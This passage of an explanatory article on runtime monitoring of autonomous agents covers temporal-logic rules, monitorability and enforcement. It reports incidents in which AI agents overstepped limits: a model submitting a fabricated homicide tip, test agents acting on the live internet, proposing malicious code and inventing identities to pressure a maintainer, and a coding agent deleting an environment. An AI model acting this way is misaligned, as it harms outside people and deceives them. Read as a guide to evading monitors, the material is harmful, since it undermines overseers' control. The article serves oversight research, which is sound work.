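# From one-time approval to continuous runtime assurance of autonomous agents

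## Why is one approval not enough for an agent that keeps changing systems?

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and intervening when it strays outside stated limits. It supplements the older practice of approval before use, in which somebody examines a system, judges its risks acceptable and lets it run. Approval alone works fairly well if the system stays as it was when examined, but autonomous agents make that difficult. An agent is a program, now usually driven by a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to deploy code, change permissions and edit the configuration of live servers, and each of these actions changes something on which the approval was based.

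Much of the technical work on this problem comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that studies monitors. A monitor is a program that checks a record of a running system's actions against a rule. Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, such as "no change without an earlier approval".

### What an approval certifies

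Suppose a company approves an operations agent. The reviewers assess a particular model with particular instructions and a fixed list of tools and permissions. They know which servers the agent will work on and for what purpose, say installing updates and restarting services that hang. Their evidence all dates from before deployment: test runs, design documents, and perhaps a trial on a copy of the live system. They therefore certify that this agent, in this configuration and for this use, carries acceptable risk as far as that evidence shows. Formal schemes, such as the US government's "authorization to operate" (an official's written acceptance of an information system's risk), add a signature and often an expiry date, but the claim is conditional in the same way.

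Three kinds of change can make the claim out of date. The most obvious is change to the system the agent works on. By the end of March, the agent has installed forty updates, opened a network port so that two services can exchange data, and given a backup job access to the customer database. These changes may all be correct. But a reviewer who concluded that a wrong command could at worst interrupt the website was assuming that the agent couldn't reach customer data, which is no longer true. Ordinary software teams change their systems too, but here the agent being approved makes the changes itself, at whatever speed it works.

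The agent also changes when a supplier replaces its model with a newer version, its memory fills with notes from earlier tasks, or an engineer adds a tool or rewrites an instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a problem of this kind in July 2026. It had long given the agents in its cybersecurity tests open internet access so that they could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models. AISI kept this permission in place as the models improved, and its *Incident Report* concedes that the institute "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

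The agent's surroundings also change, including websites, other firms' services, attackers and other agents. A web page that was harmless in March can carry hostile instructions in May, and a newly published flaw can give attackers a way in through a trusted software library. These changes are the easiest to miss because nobody notifies the reviewers of them, whereas the company's change log records changes to its own servers and suppliers usually announce new models.

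### Two cases of valid access and unsanctioned action

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. In one case, on 18 July 2026, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached an investigator.

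According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the test's instructions barred the model from logging in anywhere, opening accounts, buying things, typing in personal data and making destructive submissions. They "did not rule out form submissions", and the form was open to any visitor. The model therefore used access it plainly had and, read literally, broke none of its instructions. A false lead in a murder case may be destructive, but a program cannot check for destructiveness until somebody has defined it, and nobody had. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

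Another of the company's cases had a clearer limit. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. A monitor can easily check a rule like "never submit". The homicide tip is harder, since a monitor given the test's actual prohibitions might well not have flagged it. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal, and believes that the model in the Philadelphia case was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but a monitor can detect only the submission, not the motive behind it.

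The AISI incident was more serious. In 122 runs, the institute tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

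Here too the access was valid, and no agent broke out of the isolated test environment. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended the connection for downloading tools, but had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

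AISI reports that in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its proper scope. This may have led it to act outside that scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI cannot say when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm. The first of these actions dates from 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when a general security alert picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI writes that a monitor built to watch the evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

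*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes containment failures from authority failures. In a containment failure, the agent widens its own access by defeating a security control. In an authority failure, it stays within its access but uses it for something its principals never meant to authorise. Bhushan, who designs authorization systems for companies, classes the AISI incident as an authority failure, and the homicide tip is one too. Access controls are of limited help against authority failures because each individual request is one they should allow. The fault lies in how the agent uses its access, and often in the order of events, such as when it makes a change before approval or keeps a privilege after the task ends.

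Nothing had to change for the Philadelphia tip to go out. The instructions had a gap from the start, and the random choice of pages kept bringing the agent to surroundings that no reviewer had examined. In AISI's case, both the models and their surroundings changed. One agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, the platform where programmers publish code, and agents in later runs found and used them. A single approval can therefore fall short because the world changes afterward, or because the evidence from before deployment never covered enough of it. Monitoring the agent at work is a response to both problems, but it helps with the gap in the instructions only if somebody has written a rule that covers it.

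### Events, traces, monitors and three operators

To check behaviour against a rule, a monitor needs a record. The unit of the record is the event, one recorded action or observation. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an event five parts: an identifier, the source that reported it, its kind, a timestamp and whatever data the source supplies. A trace is the ordered sequence of events in a run. The monitor reads the trace one event at a time and, after each, gives a verdict: satisfied, violated or inconclusive. The last of these is common. As Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, points out, systems of this type can run without end, and a monitor only ever has the beginning of the run. (Which rules can reach a final verdict at all is a question with a theory of its own.)

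Ferrando also insists on distinguishing an attempt from a completed effect. If the agent requests a change to a live server and a gate refuses it, the request belongs in the audit history, but the server is unchanged. A rule about changes and a rule about requests for changes will therefore give different verdicts on the same run.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules from facts about events and operators that refer to other moments in the trace. Three operators are enough here.

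- G, "always": G *x* holds at a given moment if *x* holds then and at every later moment.
- F, "eventually": F *x* holds if *x* holds then or at some later moment.
- O, "once": O *x* holds if *x* holds then or held at some earlier moment. Bollig writes P for this operator.

An arrow stands for "if … then" and ¬ stands for "not". The formula G(*a* → F *b*) means that whenever *a* happens, *b* happens at the same moment or later.

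### Four rules for an operations agent

A disputed outage at Amazon shows why a company might want the first rule. In December 2025, engineers reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises a Financial Times report that the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* says the interruption lasted about 13 hours and affected one region in mainland China. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that staff treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

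Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It says a misconfigured role caused the trouble, which could have happened with any tool or with manual work, and that the effect was small, limited to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. The company also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Whatever the cause, if the newspaper is right about the procedure, a change to a live system went ahead without a second person's agreement. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers depend on. That safeguard is close to rule R1 below.

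One example is an operations agent that is allowed to change production and receive temporary privileges, such as an hour's access to a database. Its owner sets four rules.

| Rule | In words | In temporal logic | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No production change takes place without an earlier approval of that change | G(change → O approved) | safety |
| R2 | A revocation eventually follows every grant of a temporary privilege | G(grant → F revoke) | liveness |
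| R3 | The revocation comes within 60 minutes of the grant | G(grant → F[0, 60 min] revoke) | safety |
| R4 | The agent never edits the monitor's configuration | G ¬edit_monitor_config | safety |

In R1, "approved" means that someone agreed to one particular change, not that the agent was approved for service. Ferrando says explicitly that a model's statement that it has approval is not evidence, so the approval event has to come from a source the owner trusts, such as the system in which reviewers sign off changes. "Change" means a completed change, not a request for one.

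The table's formula for R1 is too weak for the sentence beside it. LTL propositions are only true or false, so one approval at 9 a.m. makes "O approved" true for the rest of the run, and any later change will pass. To express "of that change", the formula must identify the change: G(change(*c*) → O approved(*c*)), for every change *c*. R2 and R3 likewise have to match each revocation to the privilege it ends. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds data values of this kind, along with time limits like the one in R3. The short versions are easier to read, and harmless if the reader remembers what they omit.

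A short trace shows how the rules apply. At 09:00 a reviewer approves update 17. At 09:02 the agent receives access to a database, and at 09:05 it installs update 17, which R1 allows. At 09:20 it installs update 18 without approval. This violates R1, and an approval at 09:30 would not undo the violation. The agent still has database access at 10:02, so R3 is violated once that minute passes. R2 requires only that the access be revoked eventually, so no delay, however long, violates it. The access is revoked at 10:40.

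R3 is a safety property, while R2 is a liveness property. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows in some finite part of the trace; informally, "this never happens". R1 and R4 are also safety properties. R3 requires something to happen, but it is still a safety property because it sets a deadline, and a missed deadline is a definite event. A liveness property is a rule that no finite trace can violate for good; informally, "this eventually happens". A co-safety property is a rule whose every satisfaction shows in some finite part of the trace. For example, "the agent completes at least one test restore from backup" is a co-safety property because the first successful restore satisfies it permanently. This rule, written F *restore*, is also a liveness property, since a restore may always still come, so the two labels can overlap.

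This matters in practice to an owner who cares about leftover privileges. A monitor for R2 can never report that a privilege has lingered too long, even though people tend to write R2 first because it expresses what they mean, that privileges should not linger. R3 is cruder and its 60-minute limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a monitor can catch a breach of it.

### How monitoring differs from testing and model checking

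Testers run the system on chosen cases, normally before release, and compare the results with what they expect. This gives evidence about the real program, but only about the runs they made. According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, so a tester who made a single run would most likely have seen nothing wrong. If the runs were independent, five in a row would all be clean nearly a third of the time, though they were not quite independent because agents left accounts for one another. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of 35 runs, so a short series of tests could easily have missed the behaviour.

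Model checking, by contrast, takes a mathematical model of the system and examines in advance every behaviour the model permits, including endless ones. If the rule holds for all of them, no run of the model can break it, which is a far stronger result than any number of tests can deliver. But the result applies to the model, which may differ from the real system. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, whose model accurately reflects the implementation, from grey-box systems, whose model deliberately leaves things out, and black-box systems, which have no reliable model. An advance verdict on a grey-box model can mislead, because the model may include behaviour that the real system could never produce. An agent that is driven by a language model and acts on live websites is close to a black box. It is hard to imagine a model of Claude Haiku 4.5 that would have included the false witness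 statement among its possible behaviours.

Monitoring needs no such model. A monitor examines the current run, with the agent, the system and the surroundings as they are at that moment, so it suits a system that has changed since it was approved. However, it provides no information about runs that have not happened, and it can only check the events it receives against the rules someone thought to write.

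Bollig stresses that monitoring does not replace analysis in advance, since engineers use that analysis to build monitors and show that they are correct. Analysis in advance also helps with the system around the agent. The service that issues temporary privileges may be a small program with a few dozen states, and a model checker could show before deployment that every privilege it issues lapses within 60 minutes, as R3 requires. But what the agent does with a privilege during those 60 minutes depends on a language model's choices, which the model checker cannot examine.

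## Which requirements can a monitor decide?

A monitor can catch a breach of R3, the 60-minute limit on temporary privileges, but never a breach of R2, which sets no time limit. Because this difference comes from the rules rather than the quality of the monitors, an owner can find out before deployment which rules are worth monitoring. Doing so requires an exact definition of a verdict on an unfinished run.

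### Verdicts on an unfinished run

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor only ever has a finite one. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart dealt with this mismatch by defining LTL3, which keeps the formulas of LTL but judges finite traces with three verdicts. After a finite trace *u*, the verdict on a formula is:

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the formula;
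- violated, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

The first two verdicts are final. If every continuation of *u* satisfies the formula, so does every continuation of any longer trace that begins with *u*, because it also continues *u*. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value, and an owner should not read it as a mild form of "satisfied".

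Under this definition, the verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before any event has arrived, F *a* ("*a* happens at some point") is inconclusive, and so is F ¬*a* ("at some point there is an event without *a*"). But "F *a* or F ¬*a*" is already satisfied, because the first event will either contain *a* or not. "F *b* or F ¬*c*" also has two inconclusive halves, but the whole is inconclusive. No truth table for "or" can give both results, because the inputs are the same. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart concluded that LTL3 has no piece-by-piece definition. Amjad and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it positively and those that settle it negatively, and combining the sets instead of the verdicts. An engineer who monitors the halves of an "or" separately and then merges the verdicts may still miss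 an early answer.

### From formula to monitor

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also gave a four-step procedure that turns any LTL formula into a monitor. Bauer (2010) outlines it in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*. The procedure uses Büchi automata, which are finite sets of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an event. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can follow the trace along its arrows and pass through a marked state infinitely often.

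1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula, and another for the formula's negation.
2. In each automaton, delete the dead states, meaning those from which it can no longer accept any trace. Afterwards an automaton can go on reading only while the trace still has a continuation that it would accept.
3. Make each automaton deterministic. Where several arrows bear the same event, the new machine keeps track of the set of all states that the old one could be in.
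4. Run the two machines side by side. If the machine for the formula gets stuck, the verdict is "violated". If the machine for the negation gets stuck, it is "satisfied". While both can continue, it is "inconclusive".

The short form of R1, G(change → O approved), means that no change comes before the first approval. Its automaton starts in a waiting state. An approval takes it to a state that allows everything, a change takes it to a dead state, and other events leave it where it is. Both live states are marked. The automaton for the negation also starts in a waiting state, but a change takes it to a marked state that allows everything, and an approval takes it to a dead state. Its waiting state is unmarked because otherwise a run that waits forever would count as a violation. After step 2 deletes the dead states, step 3 changes nothing because no state has two arrows for the same event.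 The finished monitor has three states. It starts as inconclusive, moves to "satisfied" if an approval comes first or "violated" if a change comes first, and ignores all other events.

The full rule requires approval *of that change*, so its monitor keeps a copy of this small machine for each update. It can create each copy when the update's number first appears, because every unseen update is still in the starting state. The table shows the short and full versions on the morning described earlier, with the late approval of update 18 as a fifth event.

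| Time | Event | Short R1 | Copy for update 17 | Copy for update 18 | Full R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | approval of update 17 | satisfied | satisfied | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 09:02 | grant of database access | satisfied | satisfied | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 09:05 | installation of update 17 | satisfied | satisfied | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 09:20 | installation of update 18 | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |
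| 09:30 | approval of update 18 | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |

At 09:00 the short version reaches a final verdict of "satisfied", and the owner could switch its monitor off. The verdict is correct for the formula but doesn't serve the owner's purpose. An unexpectedly early "satisfied" is a good sign that a formula is too weak, and an owner can check for one before deployment by running the monitor on a few invented traces. The full rule never reaches "satisfied" while new updates can still appear. It can only be violated or remain open, as expected of a standing prohibition.

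Some monitors replace automata with formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each event. After an event without a restore, F *restore* remains F *restore*. After a restore, it becomes "true, or (true and F *restore*)", which simplifies to "true". Amjad and colleagues proved that this method gives exactly the LTL3 verdicts, provided that the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. Ordinary simplifiers miss some of these formulas. For example, one may not reduce "the next event contains *a*, or the next event does not contain *a*" to "true" until the next event arrives, so a monitor that uses it gives no wrong verdicts but gives some late.

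### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call a finite trace a good prefix for a rule if every infinite continuation satisfies the rule, and a bad prefix if none does. LTL3 gives a final verdict on these prefixes and no others. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart added the ugly prefix, which is neither good nor bad and cannot become either, however many more events the monitor observes. After an ugly prefix, the monitor reports "inconclusive" for as long as it runs.

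Many inconclusive prefixes are not ugly. At 09:05, for example, the full version of R1 was undecided, but one unapproved installation was enough to decide it. Ugly prefixes are easy to find in a finished monitor because they lead to what Bauer calls a "?-trap", an inconclusive state from which no path leads to a verdict. One of Bauer's examples requires *a* in the first event and *b* infinitely often from the second event on. If the first event lacks *a*, the monitor reports a violation at once. Otherwise it enters the trap, where it keeps running and looks the same as a monitor that might still raise an alarm.

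### What "monitorable" promises

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks formalised monitorability in 2006, relative to the trace already observed. A rule is monitorable after a trace *u* if some finite extension of *u* settles it. A weak notion requires this only for the empty trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (BLS) require it for every finite trace, so a final verdict stays reachable whatever the monitor has observed so far. "Monitorable" without qualification here means the BLS notion.

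Amjad and colleagues arranged these and other notions into a hierarchy and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle, in a development of more than 2,900 lines. The hierarchy below runs from the most demanding class to the least.

- Strongly monitorable rules get a final verdict on every infinite trace after finitely many events. These are exactly the rules that are both safety and co-safety properties, such as "the second event is a backup".
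- Safety properties guarantee a verdict on every violating trace, and co-safety properties on every satisfying one.
- Obligation properties are the rules that one can build from safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or".
- BLS-monitorable rules have no ugly prefixes.
- Weakly monitorable rules have at least one good or bad prefix.

Each class is strictly larger than the one before. The gap between obligation and BLS-monitorable rules shows how weak the BLS guarantee is, since a verdict always remains possible but may never come. One rule in this gap is "backups recur forever, or somebody declares the system retired". It is monitorable because it has no ugly prefix, as a retirement could always come next and would satisfy the rule for good. But if nobody ever retires the system, the monitor never reaches a verdict, even if the backups stopped in the first week.

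The hierarchy also has a geometric form. Let two traces be at distance 2⁻ⁿ if they agree on exactly their first *n* events, so traces that take longer to tell apart are closer. Co-safety properties are then open sets, and safety properties are closed sets. The traces that never get a verdict form the boundary between those that satisfy the rule and those that violate it. A strongly monitorable rule has no boundary, while a BLS-monitorable rule may have one, provided no finite prefix forces a run to stay on it.

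Bollig classifies short formulas that illustrate these distinctions. The table lists six, each with an example and the final verdicts a monitor could reach. X p means that p holds at the next event, which is the second event when the formula is judged from the start of the trace.

| Formula | Example | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable | Reachable final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | Logging is on at every event | yes | no | yes | violated |
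| F p | A test restore succeeds at some point | no | yes | yes | satisfied |
| GF p | Backups recur forever | no | no | no | none |
| FG p | From some point on, the configuration stays stable | no | no | no | none |
| X p ∨ GF p | The second event is a backup, or backups recur forever | no | no | no | satisfied |
| F p ∨ G r | A supervisor takes over at some point, or the agent stays in read-only mode throughout | no | no | yes | satisfied |

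The fifth formula is only weakly monitorable. If the second event is a backup, the rule is satisfied; if not, only GF p is left and the prefix is ugly. The sixth is an obligation property, monitorable because a supervisor could always take over. But its monitor can never report a violation. If the agent leaves read-only mode and no supervisor ever appears, the run breaks the rule, but at every moment one might still arrive.

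Of the four formulas that can get some verdict, only G p can set off an alarm. An owner who wants alarms therefore needs to know whether a rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation has a bad prefix, and not just whether it is monitorable.

### Why R2 never gets a verdict

R2, G(grant → F revoke), follows the request-and-response pattern, which engineers use often. A monitor can't decide R2 from any finite trace, because every finite trace has one continuation that satisfies R2 and another that violates it.

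Any finite trace *u* contains finitely many grants, so finitely many privileges are outstanding at its end. If the agent's owner then revokes all of these and the agent works forever without receiving another privilege, every grant has a later revocation and the run satisfies R2. If the agent instead receives a new privilege that nobody ever revokes, the run violates R2. The verdict after *u* is therefore inconclusive. Since *u* was arbitrary, the verdict is inconclusive after every finite trace, and even the empty trace is ugly. R2 is thus not even weakly monitorable, and its whole monitor is a trap.

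The argument assumes that both continuations are possible. The classical theory assumes this for every rule because it treats the system as a black box that can produce any sequence of events. It also assumes that the monitor sees every event. Knowledge about the system can rule out some continuations and let a monitor decide a rule it otherwise couldn't, as long as that knowledge stays true.

Another assumption is that the run never ends. That suits a server, but many agents work on a task and then stop. Once the trace is complete, a monitor can decide R2 by checking whether every grant has a later revocation, and it can decide every other rule by then too. But the answer may come only at the end of the run, and an agent that works on a server for months may have no natural end. An owner can create ends by closing the record each night and treating any privilege still outstanding as a breach,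 but that replaces "eventually" with a deadline.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a compromise called RV-LTL, which splits "inconclusive" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", according to what the answer would be if the run stopped at that moment. This works reasonably well for R2, because "presumably violated" then means that at least one privilege is outstanding, which an administrator may well want to know. It works badly for rules that require something to keep recurring. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a rule that a light be on infinitely often. If the light flashes on and off without fail, the presumptive verdict switches with every flash, even though the light is satisfying the rule. These verdicts are based only on the record so far, so they don't guarantee whether the whole run will satisfy the rule.

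### What a deadline changes

R3, G(grant → F[0, 60 min] revoke), requires the database access that the agent received at 09:02 to be revoked by 10:02. If that time has passed and the log contains no revocation, every continuation of the trace violates R3, because a continuation can only add later events. The trace so far is therefore a bad prefix. Every other missed deadline produces a bad prefix in the same way, so R3 is a safety property. A monitor can never return "satisfied" for R3, because a future grant might not be revoked in time.

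*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for bounded response rules in general, a monitor can detect every violation but cannot confirm satisfaction. The proof does not depend on the length of the deadline. A 60-day limit could also be monitored this way, though the owner would learn of a forgotten privilege two months late.

A monitor can confirm that the requirement "a test restore succeeds at some point" is satisfied, but it can never find it violated. Adding a deadline that starts from a fixed moment makes the requirement strongly monitorable, because "a test restore succeeds within 24 hours of the start" will be either satisfied or violated by the end of the first day.

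These results depend on two conditions about time. One is that time in an infinite trace eventually passes any given limit. In theory, an infinite trace could have events at half a minute, three quarters of a minute, seven eighths and so on, without ever reaching one minute, so a one-minute deadline would never pass. Amara and colleagues exclude these traces, which no real system can produce.

The other condition is that the monitor must track the passage of time even when no events arrive. This condition matters more to engineers because it concerns how the monitor works. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Time for Timed Monitorability* with a rule that requires an *a* within the first 10 time units and forbids *b* during the first 20. After an *a* at time 3 and a *c* at time 7, the verdict is inconclusive. If no other event arrives, the verdict at time 22 is "satisfied",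 because the first 20 time units have passed without a *b*. Many simple monitors run only when a new log entry arrives. If the agent stops producing log entries at 09:45 while it holds database access, such a monitor will report the missed deadline at the next log entry, perhaps the following morning, instead of at 10:02. A timer that runs the monitor when a deadline expires solves this problem.

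The short form of R3 needs only one such timer, because in that form a single revocation covers every outstanding grant. The timer starts at the first grant and stops at the next revocation. The full form matches each revocation to its privilege, so it needs a timer for each outstanding privilege.

### Combining rules

Owners usually have several rules, and the collection is monitorable if each rule is. Suppose P and Q are monitorable and the monitor has observed some finite trace. Because P is monitorable, some extension of the trace settles P. If it settles P as violated, "P and Q" is violated too. If it settles P as satisfied, a further extension settles Q, and therefore the conjunction. "Not P" is also monitorable, because negation only exchanges good and bad prefixes. "P or Q" is monitorable because it can be expressed using "and" and "not".

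Weak monitorability is not preserved in this way. For example, the rules "backups recur forever, or the second event is a login" and "backups recur forever, or the second event is not a login" each have good prefixes. Requiring both is equivalent to requiring only that backups recur forever, which has no good prefixes.

An infinite collection of monitorable requirements can also fail to be monitorable. "At least one backup happens", "at least two backups happen" and so on are each monitorable, but satisfying the whole infinite list again requires backups forever. The full version of R1 is also an infinite collection, with one rule for each possible update. It is still monitorable because each rule is a safety property, and any conjunction of safety properties, however large, is a safety property. Any violation of the conjunction violates at least one of its members, and that violation has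 a bad prefix.

The converse of the closure result is false, since a conjunction can be monitorable even when one of its rules is not. "R2 and R4" is monitorable by the BLS definition because, after any trace, the agent could still violate the conjunction by editing the monitor's configuration, which R4 forbids. A tool that tests the combined rule will therefore approve it, even though the monitor can detect only violations of R4 and R2 remains undecidable. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every rule is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. A monitor can raise alarms only for violations of the safety part, which is R4 for "R2 and R4" and forbids nothing for R2 alone. It is therefore sensible to test each rule separately before combining them.

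### Testing a rule before deployment

The most direct test for an LTL rule is to build its monitor and search it for a ?-trap. The search is quick, but the monitor can be enormous, because translating the formula into an automaton can produce one exponentially larger than the formula, and determinising that automaton can cause a second exponential increase. According to Bauer, the test's worst-case memory use is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

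Better methods exist. Bollig credits Volker Diekert, Anca Muscholl and Igor Walukiewicz with the current bounds, from 2015. If the rule is given as a Büchi automaton, deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton and is as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. If the rule is given as an LTL formula with only future operators, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and the best upper bound is EXPSPACE, or exponential memory. One would expect this higher bound from first translating the formula into an automaton, which may be exponentially larger. Bauer claimed in 2010 that polynomial memory was enough for LTL formulas too, but Bollig's notes give only the wider bounds sixteen years later, so it is safer to treat the exact complexity for LTL as unsettled.

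Whatever the answer, the lower bound means that no quick check of a formula's shape can always determine whether it is monitorable, unless some very hard problems turn out to be easy. This matters for long specifications that a team has assembled from many sources, and perhaps for rules that a language model has written and nobody has read closely. It hardly affects rules as short as R1 to R4, because their monitors have only a handful of states.

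Deadlines make the general problem harder. Researchers usually describe timed rules with timed automata, which have clocks that they can reset and compare with whole numbers. Grosen and colleagues proved that monitorability is decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata. No algorithm can decide monitorability for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata, which can describe more rules.

In the nondeterministic case, no algorithm can always compute the correct verdict from the rule's automaton alone. On the empty trace, the correct verdict is "satisfied" exactly when the rule allows every possible timed trace, and no algorithm can decide this for timed automata. The difficulty disappears if the engineer also has an automaton for the rule's negation. Engineers can always get both automata from a formula in metric interval temporal logic, a timed logic that excludes deadlines consisting of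 a single instant, by translating the formula and its negation. They can therefore build a correct monitor for a rule like R3. The undecidability result applies to procedures meant to work for every timed rule, including rules whose negation has no known automaton.

For deterministic automata, Grosen and colleagues also show how to compute the minimum time and number of events before a verdict becomes possible. After the grant at 09:02, a monitor for R3 could report "inconclusive, and no verdict before 10:02", which is more informative than "inconclusive" alone. If the bound is infinite, the owner can stop monitoring because no verdict will ever be possible.

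Amara and colleagues instead look for patterns that guarantee monitorability. Their test for metric temporal logic is easy to apply by hand. The first step is to move every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an event. The second is to look at the operators without a time limit, except "next", which is always decided at the following event.

- If the only ones left are of the "always" kind, a monitor can detect every violation.
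- If the only ones left are of the "eventually" kind, a monitor can detect every satisfaction.
- If none are left, it can detect both.

R3 passes the test for violations because it has an unlimited "always" and a limited "eventually". R4 passes too. R2 fails because it combines an unlimited "always" with an unlimited "eventually". How deeply the operators are nested makes no difference. Failing the test is a reason to re-examine a rule, but it does not prove that the rule is unmonitorable, because an equivalent formula might pass.

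A monitor can detect only some violations of the rule "after every change, a test starts within five minutes and eventually finishes". It can detect that a test hasn't started within five minutes. But "eventually finishes" has no time limit, so a test that hangs forever violates the rule without producing a bad prefix, and the monitor can't detect the violation. A casual reader might miss this because the rule includes a deadline for starting.

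The 2025 and 2026 papers would classify this rule differently. Grosen and colleagues would call it strongly monitorable, their term for the BLS notion, not the strong class of Amjad and colleagues. A violation always remains possible, because another change could come without a test starting in time. Amara and colleagues would call the rule unmonitorable, because they require the monitor to catch either all violations or all satisfactions. This stricter definition is the better guide for an owner who relies on alarms. It would also have rejected "R2 and R4".

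### Rules that compare several runs

All the rules so far describe a single run, but some important security requirements relate several runs to one another. Computer scientists call these requirements hyperproperties. One example is "secrets do not affect outputs", which means that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever secrets the agent has read.

Suppose the agent reads a database password and then publishes a status report. The trace contains both events, but not the report the agent would have published if the password had been different. The same trace could come from a harmless agent that would have written the same report whatever the password was, or from one that hides the password in its choice of words. A monitor that observes only this run therefore can't establish either a violation or compliance.

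Bollig studies a related requirement called opacity, which says that an outside observer must never be able to infer that a secret event has occurred. In one example, the observer sees the same event at every step, and in some runs a secret event accompanies one of these visible events. The observer cannot infer the secret event because every visible record fits both a run with it and a run without it. Checking this requires knowing which runs the system *could* produce, so the check belongs in analysis done beforehand with a model of the system. If the observer can also see timestamps, even a complete model may not be enough, because Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide opacity for all systems described by timed automata.

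A monitor with access to several runs can refute some requirements that a single-run monitor cannot. Borzoo Bonakdarpour, Bernd Finkbeiner and others have developed such monitors for HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can express relations between traces. Two runs with the same public inputs and different outputs refute "secrets do not affect outputs" as stated, but no collection of matching runs proves compliance, because the next run might differ. If a requirement has the form "for every run there is another run such that …", a finite collection can't generally prove or refute it, because the missing run may still appear.

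Language-model agents usually choose words partly at random, so two runs will often produce different outputs even when both the inputs and the secrets are identical. Almost every such agent would therefore break the rule if it were applied literally. The owner would have to hold the randomness constant or compare how often each output occurs over many runs, and both are closer to testing than to monitoring.

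A single-run monitor can only check a substitute, such as "no outgoing message ever contains a stored password". This is a safety property of the form G ¬*leak*, and a monitor can detect each violation if it can recognise the password. It will catch an agent that copies the password into a message but miss one that encodes the password, paraphrases a confidential document or lets a secret influence its recommendation.

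## What can a monitor prevent, and what can it only report?

The monitor for R1, the rule against production changes without an earlier approval, returned "violated" at 09:20, after the agent had installed update 18. Reporting a violation that has already happened is detection. Enforcement prevents the violation by blocking, changing or adding actions. To enforce R1, a monitor needs a decision boundary, a point where the system holds an action until the monitor has returned a decision. With one, the monitor would have received the request to install update 18, found no approval and blocked the installation.

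Whether a monitor can detect a violation depends on the rule and the trace. Preventing one also depends on how the monitor can control the system, so a rule that is easy to monitor may still be impossible to enforce.

### Monitors that can only halt the program

Much of the theory goes back to Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The paper considers monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and most operating system access controls do. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

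1. The monitor sees only the current run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. This already excludes "secrets do not affect outputs", which compares several runs.
2. The monitor does not know the future. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop the program even if a later event could put things right, because the program might end before that event. Every extension of a violating trace must therefore count as a violation too.
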